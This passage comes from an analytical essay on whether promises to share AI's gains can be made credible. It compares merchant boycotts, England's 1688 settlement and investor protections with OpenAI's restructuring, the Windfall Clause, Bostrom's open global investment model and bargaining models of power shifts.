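In all these cases, the host wanted money, technology or a market that somebody outside it had. Individual medieval merchants had much less power over the rulers whose ports they visited. A ruler could promise them safety and then seize their cargoes, and none of them could stop him alone. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast explained in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994) how merchants could protect themselves by organising.

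Suppose a port earns its ruler 100 a year from a thousand merchants. The market is nearly full, so the last hundred merchants add only 0.2 a year. If the ruler robs a hundred merchants of goods worth 5, and only they stay away, he loses 0.2 a year from next year onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 1.8 today, so he still gains from the robbery. If all thousand merchants stay away for good, the loss is worth 900 today, far more than the goods he took.

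But a boycott gives merchants a reason to break it. Once most of them have left, goods are scarce in the port and anyone who returns can charge high prices. The ruler can also credibly promise to treat returning merchants well, because while they are few, each is worth a great deal to him. A merchant who thinks only of his own profit will go back, and the boycott collapses. So the threat works only if the merchants can punish their own members for trading with the ruler. Greif and his co-authors think this was an important function of merchant guilds and of associations such as the Hanseatic League, a group of mostly German trading towns.

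One example is the Hanseatic towns' embargo against Norway in 1284. The towns stopped shipping grain there, and Norway, which depended on imported grain, had to give in. Bremen refused to join, and the other towns shut it out of their association.

The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie rejects this explanation in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011). She thinks that guilds mainly won monopolies for their members, often by paying rulers, and that this harmed their customers and other merchants. Many boycotts were about these privileges and had little to do with safety. Merchants without a guild also traded securely in many places. Oscar Gelderblom adds in *Cities of Commerce* (2013) that Bruges, Antwerp and Amsterdam protected foreigners better over time because they were competing for trade.

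Either account could explain why a ruler protected visiting merchants, and both depend on the merchants having other places to trade. If only one port sold what they wanted, a boycott would have been very expensive for them, and competition between cities would not have helped them. A ruler who earned most of his income from his own land would also have had less to fear from losing their trade.

### England's lenders and the Crown

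A ruler may also be unable to break a promise without the help of people who want it kept. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). In the seventeenth century, English kings forced wealthy subjects to lend to them and sometimes repaid them late or not at all. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million he owed, mainly to London bankers. The law gave creditors little protection, partly because the king could dismiss judges who displeased him.

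In the revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II and put William and Mary on the throne. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for taxes, and Parliament met every year. A law of 1701 stopped future monarchs from dismissing judges at will. Many members of Parliament had lent money to the government or had friends who had, so a king who wanted to default needed the agreement of people who would lose money. They could refuse him taxes, and Parliament had shown twice in forty years that it could remove a king.

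In response, lenders seem to have become more willing to lend to the government. By North and Weingast's figures, its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on long-term loans in 1693 but only 3% by 1739.

Other economic historians doubt that the new constitution caused this change. Gregory Clark studied returns on land and other private investments, and argued in a 1996 paper that English property had already been safe for generations before 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the British government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades after the revolution, rising and falling with wars. If the revolution had made the government's promises credible at once, these costs should have fallen sooner.

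In *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), David Stasavage gives a reason for the delay. A parliament can default just as a king can, so lenders also had to care about who controlled it. He found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party closer to the lenders, were in power, and that its credit became reliable only after the Whigs had established long-lasting dominance. On this view, dividing power protects a promise when some of those who share the power have a strong interest in keeping the promise.

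Foreign investors had no vote in England, but the Dutch still bought a good deal of British debt. They held the same kinds of securities as English lenders, so the government couldn't default on all of its debt without hurting its own voters. Kennecott lacked this protection, because Chile could spare its other creditors and take Kennecott's mine. The British government could still have singled out the Dutch, but it would have had to find out which securities they owned and risk frightening the other holders.

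Parliament's control over the Crown also depended on the Crown's need for money. A king with a large income of his own and a loyal army would have had much less reason to call a parliament or obey its judges.

| Device | Who must act? | Can they still act after power shifts? | Would acting pay them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in stages | The investor | Until the host no longer wants the next stage | Usually, since going ahead would risk more money |
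| Holding back technology or parts | The investor or supplier | Until the host finds a substitute | Yes, unless the lost sales matter more |
| Spreading production over several countries | The investor and whoever controls the other stages | While the host has no other buyers or suppliers | Often, but a rival can profit by stepping in |
| Involving lenders, customers and suppliers | Any of them | While the host needs them | Not if the host spares them |
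| Political risk insurance | The insurer, and often its government | It can still pay, but needs a hold over the host to recover the money | It has a duty to pay but a reason to dispute the claim |
| World Bank loan with a foreign account | The Bank | Until the host can repay or do without it | Only in part, since the Bank also wants its projects to continue |
| Local co-owners | The co-owners | While they keep their political influence | Not if they can take over the investor's share |
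| Collective boycott | Nearly all merchants | While the host needs their trade | Only if the group punishes those who break ranks |
| Dividing power within the state | Parliament and the courts | While the ruler can't govern without them | Yes, if enough of their members would lose by a default |

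## What have AI sharing promises borrowed from investor protection?

In 2019 OpenAI made the best-known promise to share the gains from AI. It had started four years earlier as a nonprofit research organisation meant to benefit humanity, but it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a commercial arm and capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board also controlled the company, which gave the promise some of the protection that Parliament gave England's lenders.

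### How OpenAI replaced its profit cap

OpenAI still needed money, and later investors disliked the arrangement. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company didn't restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, but it could cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. In effect, these investors paid in stages and used the next instalment to get better terms. The people who were supposed to benefit from the cap couldn't do the same, because they had nothing that OpenAI still needed.

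In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control in exchange for shares. Former employees, academics and charities asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI had its headquarters, and Delaware, where it was incorporated, to stop the plan. These officials had the power to act because American states supervise charities and can go to court if a charity gives up its assets for too little or abandons its purpose.

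After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the company. The restructuring went through that October. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee could stop the release of a model. On safety and security, the directors had to put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits. OpenAI also had to give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes.

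The attorneys general did not preserve the cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

To see how the exchange changed the promise, let *V* be everything the company eventually pays its owners and *C* the total of the investors' caps. In a simplified version of the old structure, the nonprofit would have received whatever remained of *V* after the investors took *C*. It now receives 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when *V* is about 1.35*C*. If the caps totaled $1 trillion, the results would be as follows.

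| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

These figures ignore the extra shares the nonprofit may receive and the dilution of its stake when the company sells new shares. The exchange leaves the nonprofit richer if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success. But the cap was meant for an extraordinary success, and in that case the nonprofit gave up most of what OpenAI had promised it, unless it receives a very large number of extra shares.

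The attorneys general could still act after OpenAI had become rich, because their authority didn't depend on OpenAI needing anything from them. Their motives offered weaker protection than their authority, because they are elected and answer to voters in two American states, while OpenAI was meant to benefit all of humanity.

Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it for $150 billion, according to Tabios (2026) in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. He claimed, among other things, that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland decided in under two hours that he had sued too late, as Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they reached that conclusion, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according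 to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The judge adopted their verdict two days later.

Infobae says the judge then closed the case, but Mondaq describes competition claims, OpenAI's counterclaims and court-ordered mediation as still under way in August. Musk had said he would appeal. No court has ruled on the charitable promise itself.

The time limit would be a problem for many sharing promises. OpenAI moved away from its original structure over several years, first by creating a commercial arm, then by forming closer ties to Microsoft, and finally by exchanging the cap for shares. Someone who objects to a gradual change has to decide when it has become a breach. A claimant may have little damage to show early on, but may lose the right to sue by waiting.

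### Who would enforce the Windfall Clause?

The Windfall Clause would turn a similar promise into a contract. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in a 2020 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. An AI company would agree in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. The rate would rise in steps as profits grew, like an income tax.

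Say a company has agreed to give away 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company that earns $3.2 trillion in a year owes 20% of the $2 trillion above the threshold, or $400 billion. A company that never earns more than $1.2 trillion in a year owes nothing.

This makes the clause cheap to sign, because a company gives up money only in a future that most of its shareholders consider unlikely. O'Keefe and his co-authors thought that companies might sign to win goodwill from the public, governments and their own staff, and that American law gives directors enough freedom to do so. But because signing costs so little, it is weak evidence that the company will pay.

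Somebody would need the right to sue, and since the world's population can't bring a case, the natural choice is a charity or trust set up to receive the money. It would have a clear interest in collecting, and it could still go to court after the company had become rich. But it would depend on the courts of the company's own country, and on a government willing to let $400 billion a year leave.

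The company could also try to keep its profits below the threshold by moving them to a sister company that hadn't signed, paying them out as salaries, or spending them on more data centres. A careful contract could block some of these routes. John Bridge's *The Windfall Clause Has a Remedies Problem* (2022) raised the deeper objection that ordinary legal remedies may not work against a company powerful enough to earn such profits.

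The host government is also a danger, because it isn't a party to the contract. A company that earned several per cent of world output would attract new taxes before the trust received any money. If the government took the profits first, the company would owe the trust less without breaking its promise.

### A company the whole world could own

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) addresses this danger directly. It suggests letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy, labour market and national security. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate these companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Even rival powers could invest, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for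 any one country.

He prefers shares to a new international body partly because property law has already been tested, and partly because AI companies and their investors might accept the plan. He compares it with a project run by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini index of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. The shareholding model is therefore only slightly more equal on this measure, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on governments or charities to buy for them.

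Bostrom expects governments to be tempted to interfere. Defence contractors have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. But an AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs. He suggests borrowing several defences from oil and mining companies that operate under unreliable governments.

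The first borrowed protection is wide ownership. Powerful people in the host country who own shares would oppose a confiscation, which is also why foreign companies sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors. These shareholders can act for as long as they have political influence. They would certainly lose from a tax on every owner, but they might gain if the government took only the foreigners' shares.

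A government can single out foreigners without seizing their property. The United States already withholds tax from dividends paid to foreign investors. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised this and similar taxes by up to 20 percentage points for investors from countries whose own taxes Washington considered unfair. American shareholders would not have paid the increase. Congress dropped the measure a few weeks later, after the threat led other rich countries to agree to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax.

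Wide foreign ownership also increases what the host country could gain from expropriation. Suppose an American AI company is worth $2 trillion and foreigners own 40% of it. If the government canceled the foreigners' shares and nothing else changed, the American owners' stake would grow by $800 billion, from $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion.

Bostrom would reduce this gain by keeping some of the company's data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them in response. If these data centres account for 30% of the company's value, the rest is worth $1.4 trillion, and Americans gain only $200 billion from seizing it. If only the company's value counts, seizure stops being profitable once the share of that value beyond the host's reach matches the foreigners' stake, here 40%. A company that gives foreigners a larger stake therefore needs to move more of its business abroad.

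A foreign government that dared to could seize a data centre on its own soil even after the United States had become much stronger. It might benefit at first, but the chips would soon be out of date, and the United States could cut off the supply of new ones, as it once cut off spare parts for Iran's fighter jets. The seizure would also compensate the wrong people. If the United Arab Emirates took over a data centre in Abu Dhabi, a shareholder in Brazil would still have lost everything.

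Bostrom would also keep intellectual property abroad, including model weights. A copper company that moves its ore out of the country takes it away from the host government, but storing a copy of the weights in Switzerland doesn't remove the copy in California. The foreign owners would have a copy to use, but seizing the California copy would be no less attractive to the government. The second copy also gives thieves another place to attack. And if the company's managers live in the United States, the government can order them to hand over the passwords.

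### Keys held by many countries

Bostrom's most unusual proposal is a shared lock on the data centres. Several countries would each hold a secret digital key and use it to send regular signed messages. The American data centres would run only while enough of these messages arrived. If the United States seized the company, the other countries could withhold their messages until it respected their rights.

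Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from at least four of them to run. Any six countries can then stop the data centres by staying silent, but five cannot. In general, if *M* countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from *N* of them, it takes *M* − *N* + 1 countries to stop the data centres.

Bostrom reasonably wants to avoid giving any one country the power to stop the whole project, because that country could use it for blackmail. But this protection makes it easier to defeat the lock by dividing its holders. After a seizure, the United States would need only four of the nine countries to keep sending messages. It could offer those four their dividends, or privileged access to its best models, and ignore the rest. If the machines needed all nine messages, the United States would have to satisfy everybody. The Western oil companies had the same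 problem when France agreed to buy Iraq's nationalised oil.

Countries that stopped the data centres would lose any AI services that ran on them, and the shares they wanted to protect would fall. The countries might still do it if they expected to lose the shares anyway, or if a brief stoppage was enough to bring the United States back to negotiations.

The most serious weakness is that the host country has the chips and can order engineers to remove the lock or replace the locked parts. How long that would take depends on how deeply the designers built the lock into the hardware. If it took two years, the lock would be a powerful deterrent, but if advanced AI helped the engineers do it in a week, the keys would be almost useless. The key-holders therefore can't know at the start whether they will still be able to act after the balance of power has shifted. Unlike a treaty, though, the lock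 stops something the host wants without needing approval from the host's courts.

### Would an investment treaty cover the shares?

Bostrom suggests that a willing government could write its promises to foreign investors into treaties. The United States has about forty bilateral investment treaties in force, mostly with developing and formerly communist countries, and some of its trade agreements contain similar promises. These agreements usually cover even small shareholdings and generally protect investments by states as well as by companies. Singapore's state funds could probably rely on the country's trade agreement with the United States, which includes investor–state arbitration.

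Many of the most important potential shareholders are not covered by such a treaty. The United States has no treaty that gives investors from China, India, Japan, Norway, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or most of western Europe a general right to take it to arbitration. An investor from one of these countries might buy shares through a company in Singapore, much as Yukos's owners used companies in Cyprus. But modern American treaties usually let the US government refuse protection to a company that is owned by outsiders and does no real business in the treaty country.

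A special tax on foreign shareholders would be difficult to challenge even with a treaty. The main promises in the 2012 US model treaty don't cover most tax measures. An investor can argue that a tax amounts to expropriation, but must first ask the tax authorities of both countries whether it does. If both authorities agree within 180 days that it does not, the investor can't take that claim to arbitration.

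A self-judging security exception would weaken the treaty further. A shareholder could still challenge ordinary mistreatment, such as a regulator's unfair decision that the state did not defend on security grounds, but probably not the seizure of a leading AI company.

Foreign shareholders might do better under the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. In 1931 the Supreme Court confirmed that this protects foreigners too, in a case brought by a Russian company over ship contracts the government had requisitioned during the First World War. The protection is weaker when the US is at war with the shareholder's own country. In 1918 American officials auctioned the US business of the German company Bayer, including its aspirin trademark, to an American buyer for about $5.3 million. A Chinese fund would have to consider that precedent, which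 matters because citizens of rival powers are the people most in need of reassurance under Bostrom's model.

### Can the United States bind itself?

Some critics think the model fails because, after Donald Trump's treatment of allies and trade agreements, no foreign government can rely on an American guarantee. Bostrom has replied that this goes too far. International investors still want American assets, and the yields on thirty-year US government bonds, though higher than in 2020, are not very high by historical standards. He argues that if foreigners have lost faith in other American commitments but still trust American property law, shares are a better basis for a bargain than a political promise.

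The bond market is only weak evidence for this. Americans own most US government debt, so a default would mainly hurt the government's own voters, whereas a measure against foreign shareholders could spare those voters. Investors may also buy American bonds because the alternatives look worse. Still, the reply answers the strongest version of the criticism, that the United States cannot guarantee anything, because investors who believed that would demand much higher interest.

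In the 1980s US federal regulators persuaded investors to take over failing savings banks by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress then abolished the rules, but in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts with them. Foreign shareholders in an AI company would therefore be safer with a signed contract than with the speeches and pledges that Bostrom calls better than nothing.

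The other example involved far more money. The US government had promised to repay many of its bonds in dollars of a fixed gold value. Congress cancelled that promise in 1933, during the Depression, and the government then cut the dollar's gold value by about 41%. In 1935 the Supreme Court said that Congress had no right to break the promise on the government's own bonds. But it also ruled that the bondholder who had sued hadn't shown any loss, so he received nothing extra.

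A second criticism concerns China, the other country most likely to produce a leading AI company. Its courts are less independent, its ruling party can intervene in companies, and foreign investors have weaker rights. Bostrom accepts that this makes the model less likely there, but he says it doesn't make the model less desirable, because a Chinese version would by definition give foreign investors reasonably reliable protection.

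As he admits, the disagreement is partly about words. Defining the model as one in which the promise holds is legitimate if the aim is to compare possible futures, and a China that protected foreign shareholders might well be better than one that didn't. But the definition doesn't give a partner deciding whether to buy shares a reason to believe the promise. The partner needs to know how China, or the United States, could make its protection reliable.

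Other critics object that the model would hand enormous fortunes to founders and early investors who, in the critics' view, have made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answers that governments could still tax them, for instance with an extra 10% on incomes or gains above a trillion dollars. Only rates approaching 100% would count as confiscation and break the model. A host government could therefore raise the tax in steps across a very wide range, as Britain did with its tax on North Sea oil.

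### Who owns the AI companies in late 2026

Buying shares in a leading AI company has become much easier since Bostrom wrote. Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta were already listed. Musk's AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did the same on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, and raised another $26 billion from a group of technology companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

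Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for small investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. British savers could apply through a separate offer (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

But the new shareholders have little say. The public offering amounted to roughly 7% of the company. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's registration document as letting the founders run it indefinitely, and overrule the trust if employees support them. Bostrom allows for shares with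 unequal votes, but Anthropic's listing falls well short of his ideal, which is to distribute both votes and profits widely.

This could make foreign ownership safer in one respect. A government is less likely to fear foreign shareholders who can't influence the company, so it has a weaker security case for removing them. But without that influence, the shareholders also can't resist removal from inside the company.

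Foreign governments were among the owners before the listing. Singapore's fund GIC and Qatar's state fund had invested in Anthropic, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX had invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Norway's oil fund holds shares in thousands of listed companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. SoftBank, a private company, held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. These investors have already put in their money, so most of them are in the mine owner's position. The difference is that an AI company with huge bills for data centres may want them to invest again. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other goods at about $895 billion.

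One investor may have had a stronger position. The Tech Portal lists the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the buyers in the $26 billion share sale, though Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) lists Amazon but not TSMC. If TSMC did buy shares, it's the kind of shareholder an American government would be most reluctant to expropriate, because American AI companies can't easily get their most advanced chips from anyone else.

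The United States still limits what foreigners may own. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can block a foreign takeover or attach conditions to it. A 2018 law extended its powers to some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions, or access to technical secrets. Someone in Oslo who buys a few Anthropic shares on the stock market gets none of these. A state fund that wanted real influence would have to accept a review. Bostrom recognises that investors from countries under sanctions would need special permission.

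In 2024 Congress, citing national security, ordered TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a year later ByteDance handed control to a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners and kept just under 20%. ByteDance had controlled the business rather than holding a passive stake in someone else's company, so the case isn't a direct precedent for Bostrom's model, but it shows that Congress and the courts will accept a forced sale when the owner is from a rival power.

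In 2026 the government also showed that it can restrict an AI company's business without touching its shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) summarises the warnings in the company's prospectus. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the defence department declared the company a supply-chain risk. In June the commerce department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. A partner that had accepted access to those models as its share of the gains would have suddenly lost it, even if Anthropic wanted to honour the promise.

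Investors knew all this when they bought the shares in November. They may have thought the government was unlikely to go much further, or that the possible profits justified the risk, but we can't determine which from the share price.

Proposals for a government takeover of AI have so far been less direct than outright nationalisation. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up running the most advanced AI work, in close partnership with the companies. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government-funded AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Neither plan required the state to seize shares. The government could buy most of what the companies make, put its own people inside them and decide who may use their models, while foreign investors kept their shares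 and received whatever profit was left.

The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel at less than the market price, mostly in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. Intel issued new shares to the government, which reduced every existing owner's percentage. Foreign shareholders lost no more than American ones, so nobody could accuse the government of singling out foreigners.

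## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Governments that broke their bargains with investors gained control of one industry, but they still needed customers, lenders and spare parts. After Chile nationalised its copper mines, it still had to sell the copper, and after Chad rewrote its oil law, it still needed ExxonMobil to keep pumping. An AI leader might gain far more than one industry, gain it faster, and end up needing no partners at all. It could also copy software to somewhere a partner can't reach, which is impossible with a mine, and it might no longer care what foreign courts and markets do. Each of these differences would leave a partner worse off than the investors were, but none is certain, so a partner needs to know what evidence would show that they are real.

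### When power shifts too fast for a deal

Powell was explaining wars, but his condition for when a bargain must fail applies more widely. Two parties divide an income that arrives every year. Neither can bind itself for the future, but either can stop bargaining and use its power to settle the division for good, which destroys some of the income. One side is growing stronger, and to keep the other side from acting while it still can, it has to promise that side enough of the future income. But the rising side won't honour a promise that leaves it with less than it could later take. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, no promise is both big enough and believable, even though both sides understand the situation perfectly. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell had already found the same mechanism in studies of coups and prolonged civil wars.

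A partner that distrusts an AI leader's promise to share the gains can use its power to contest the lead. It might withhold its chips, data or engineers to stall the leader's project, or put them into a rival project and race. A mining company that distrusts a host government can keep its money at home, but it can't become a copper-producing country. Some AI partners could become the leader themselves, so they have more to give up by trusting someone else to lead.

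In an example that is not Powell's, advanced AI yields an income of 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, this income stream is worth 10 today. A contest destroys 20% of that value through duplicated research and idle data centres, and the winner takes the remaining 8. The partner has a 60% chance of winning now, so its expected payoff from a contest is 4.8.

Suppose that if the partner waits, its chance falls to 40% next year and stays there. The leader could then expect 60% of 8, or 4.8, from a contest, and it will never accept less than that. This leaves at most 5.2 for the partner, worth 4.68 today. If the leader also hands over the whole of this year's income, it can credibly offer 5.68. That beats 4.8, so a deal exists. In general, if *p* is the partner's chance next year, the most the leader can credibly offer today is

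1 + 0.9 × [10 − 8(1 − *p*)].

| Partner's chance next year | What the leader will insist on next year | Most it can credibly offer today | Does this beat 4.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2 | 7.12 | Yes |
| 40% | 4.8 | 5.68 | Yes |
| 28% | 5.76 | 4.82 | Barely |
| 10% | 7.2 | 3.52 | No |

A partner that expects its chance to fall to 10% does better to contest at once, but a slower fall can leave room for a deal. If the chance drops from 60% to 10% in three equal yearly steps, the leader's best offer is 4.75, which is slightly too little. With four steps, the leader can credibly offer 5.28, provided the partner receives all the income until the last step. Such a deal works only if the leader is willing to take no income for several years while it grows stronger.

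The leader's later promises are believable because a contest would do damage that the leader wants to avoid. If AI let the leader win next year without destroying anything, the leader would insist on 6 instead of 4.8 when the partner's chance of winning was 40%. Its best offer today would drop to 4.6, and the deal would fail. A partner therefore has to consider how much a contest would destroy, as well as how likely the leader is to win.

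The chip deal is harder still because the chips themselves help the leader pull ahead. Fearon showed that bargaining over a source of power can work if each small concession shifts power only a little. It breaks down when a concession causes a jump in power, as when an army gains a mountain pass. Powell added that the jump must be large. If a contest destroys 20% of the prize, even very patient parties will find a deal unless the jump is at least 25 percentage points. He thought jumps of that size implausible for mountain passes and rivers. A shipment of chips that let AI systems take over most AI research might be more likely to cause one.

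This mechanism threatens deals with partners that are strong now and expect to be weak soon. Most countries, however, have almost no chance of leading in AI. If such a country has a 5% chance of leading today and none next year, contesting is worth only 0.4 to it. The leader can easily promise that much, so the bargain holds, but on very poor terms for the country.

History gives some reason to expect slower change. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large, rapid economic shifts between states "exceedingly rare". AI would look like an exception if the leading country's advantage over its nearest foreign rival grew with each new generation of models, and if independent researchers found that AI was speeding up AI research. It would also be a bad sign if the leader began keeping its best systems for its own use, because a partner could then misjudge the gap until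 it was too late to contest it.

### Paying a rival or teaching it

Suppose the leader pays a country that is one year behind to stay out of the race. Each year the leader advances and the other country stands still. Once the gap reaches three years, the other country can no longer race effectively, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The other country can foresee this, so it will restart its programme while racing is still worthwhile. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier. The bargain can unravel from the end, as an investment agreement with a known last year does.

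Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose a way around this in *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 working paper. They model two competitors developing technologies whose benefits go mainly to whoever deploys them, while the risks fall on everyone. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader hands over older knowledge as it makes new discoveries, the laggard stays behind but the gap doesn't grow. The laggard can still resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

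In the model, when the rewards of winning are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win than settle for the older discoveries the leader would share. A leader that is very far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

If the model is right, such a country should be wary of taking its share of the gains in cash or as access to the leader's systems. Cash doesn't keep its researchers up to date, and the leader can switch off access just when the laggard needs it. Knowledge that the laggard's own engineers have learned to use is harder to take back. *The IAEA Solution* says that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly, which matters because a government could hide at least some AI research.

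The paper takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency and its model from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, though American and Soviet protection of allies also helped. But the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Sharing knowledge preserves the laggard's threat because it brings the forbidden technology within the laggard's reach, and a nervous leader may refuse to share for that reason.

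Staying ready to race also costs money, because the laggard has to pay for researchers and data centres that it hopes never to use in a race. Powell describes a similar problem between armed states, where a government may prefer one costly war to paying for deterrence for ever. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. A laggard that finds its standby programme too expensive might likewise decide to race now, or let the programme decay and lose its leverage.

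The pact has a more basic limit for anyone who hopes to share in the gains later. The threat to resume the race works only while the laggard can still catch up. If the leader reaches a decisive breakthrough, the laggard's engineers may no longer be able to do so, and nothing in the pact requires the leader to share the gains that follow.

### When the leader needs nobody

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a leader that, unlike Chile or Chad, might not need the rest of the world. It describes how the first project to build AGI might quickly develop AI far beyond human ability, automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. The project could then become a world government in practice, whether or not anyone had planned it.

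The note calls this speculative and also considers a less dramatic outcome, in which bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. The outcome would depend on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the leading project can go without outsiders. The last matters most for a promise to share the gains, because Thomas and Worrall's model applies only if the host loses something when the company leaves. A fully self-sufficient leader would lose nothing if outsiders withdrew.

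Forethought thinks other countries might preserve the balance of power by threatening war or by withholding components essential for making chips. They could use those threats to obtain the leader's model weights. An ordinary company can't threaten its host with war, so some partner countries have leverage that investors lacked. Withholding components is closer to what Western companies did to Iran's oil industry and air force. Like those companies, chip suppliers would have to agree among themselves and act before the leader found substitutes.

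For now their position is strong. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. TSMC's new plants in Arizona reduce the leader's risk of losing access to Taiwan, but the plants still depend on Dutch machines, German mirrors and engineers trained in Taiwan. Anthropic's very large commitments to buy and lease computing power show how much a leading AI company still needed from others in late 2026.

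A large chip plant in the United States would therefore be weak evidence that the country no longer needed partners. Stronger evidence would be a chip industry that could keep producing for years after foreign suppliers stopped sending machines, parts and technicians. Another sign would be a leader that turned down foreign capital because it could finance its next data centres from its own profits.

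Forethought would prefer a joint project run by several democratic countries, partly so that no single government could turn it into an autocracy. But if the group included every important chip supplier, countries outside it would lose their best leverage, as Forethought recognises. A supplier that joined would exchange a threat it could carry out alone for a vote in an organisation. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens when the other members outvote it.

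Forethought also suggests starting with a temporary arrangement and renegotiating it after a fixed number of years, as the countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat did. People would probably design a better government for a world with AGI once they understood that world. For a weaker partner, however, this would schedule an obsolescing bargain. Bostrom notes that the United States dominated Intelsat at first and other countries gained power over time. But a satellite network needs customers and ground stations in many countries, so the United States still had reason to accommodate them. A leader with AGI might have no such reason when it came time to renegotiate.

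### What the leader can copy

Unlike an oil company whose field is seized, an AI company can keep its model when a government seizes the data centre running it. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Suppose a data centre there contains $20 billion worth of chips and runs a model worth $200 billion to its owner. In a dispute with the Emirates, the owner could delete the copy of the model in Abu Dhabi, or rely on encryption to make it useless to them. If the Emirates then seized the chips, the owner would lose some computing power but could keep using its copy of the model in America.

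A partner that supplies data or research has another problem, because the leader can keep a copy. A chip supplier can stop the next shipment, but a hospital system that has handed over twenty years of patient records can't take them back. The hospital system could withhold next year's records, but they may add little to what the leader already has. Such a partner is more exposed than the owner of a copper mine, who can at least withhold maintenance and new equipment.

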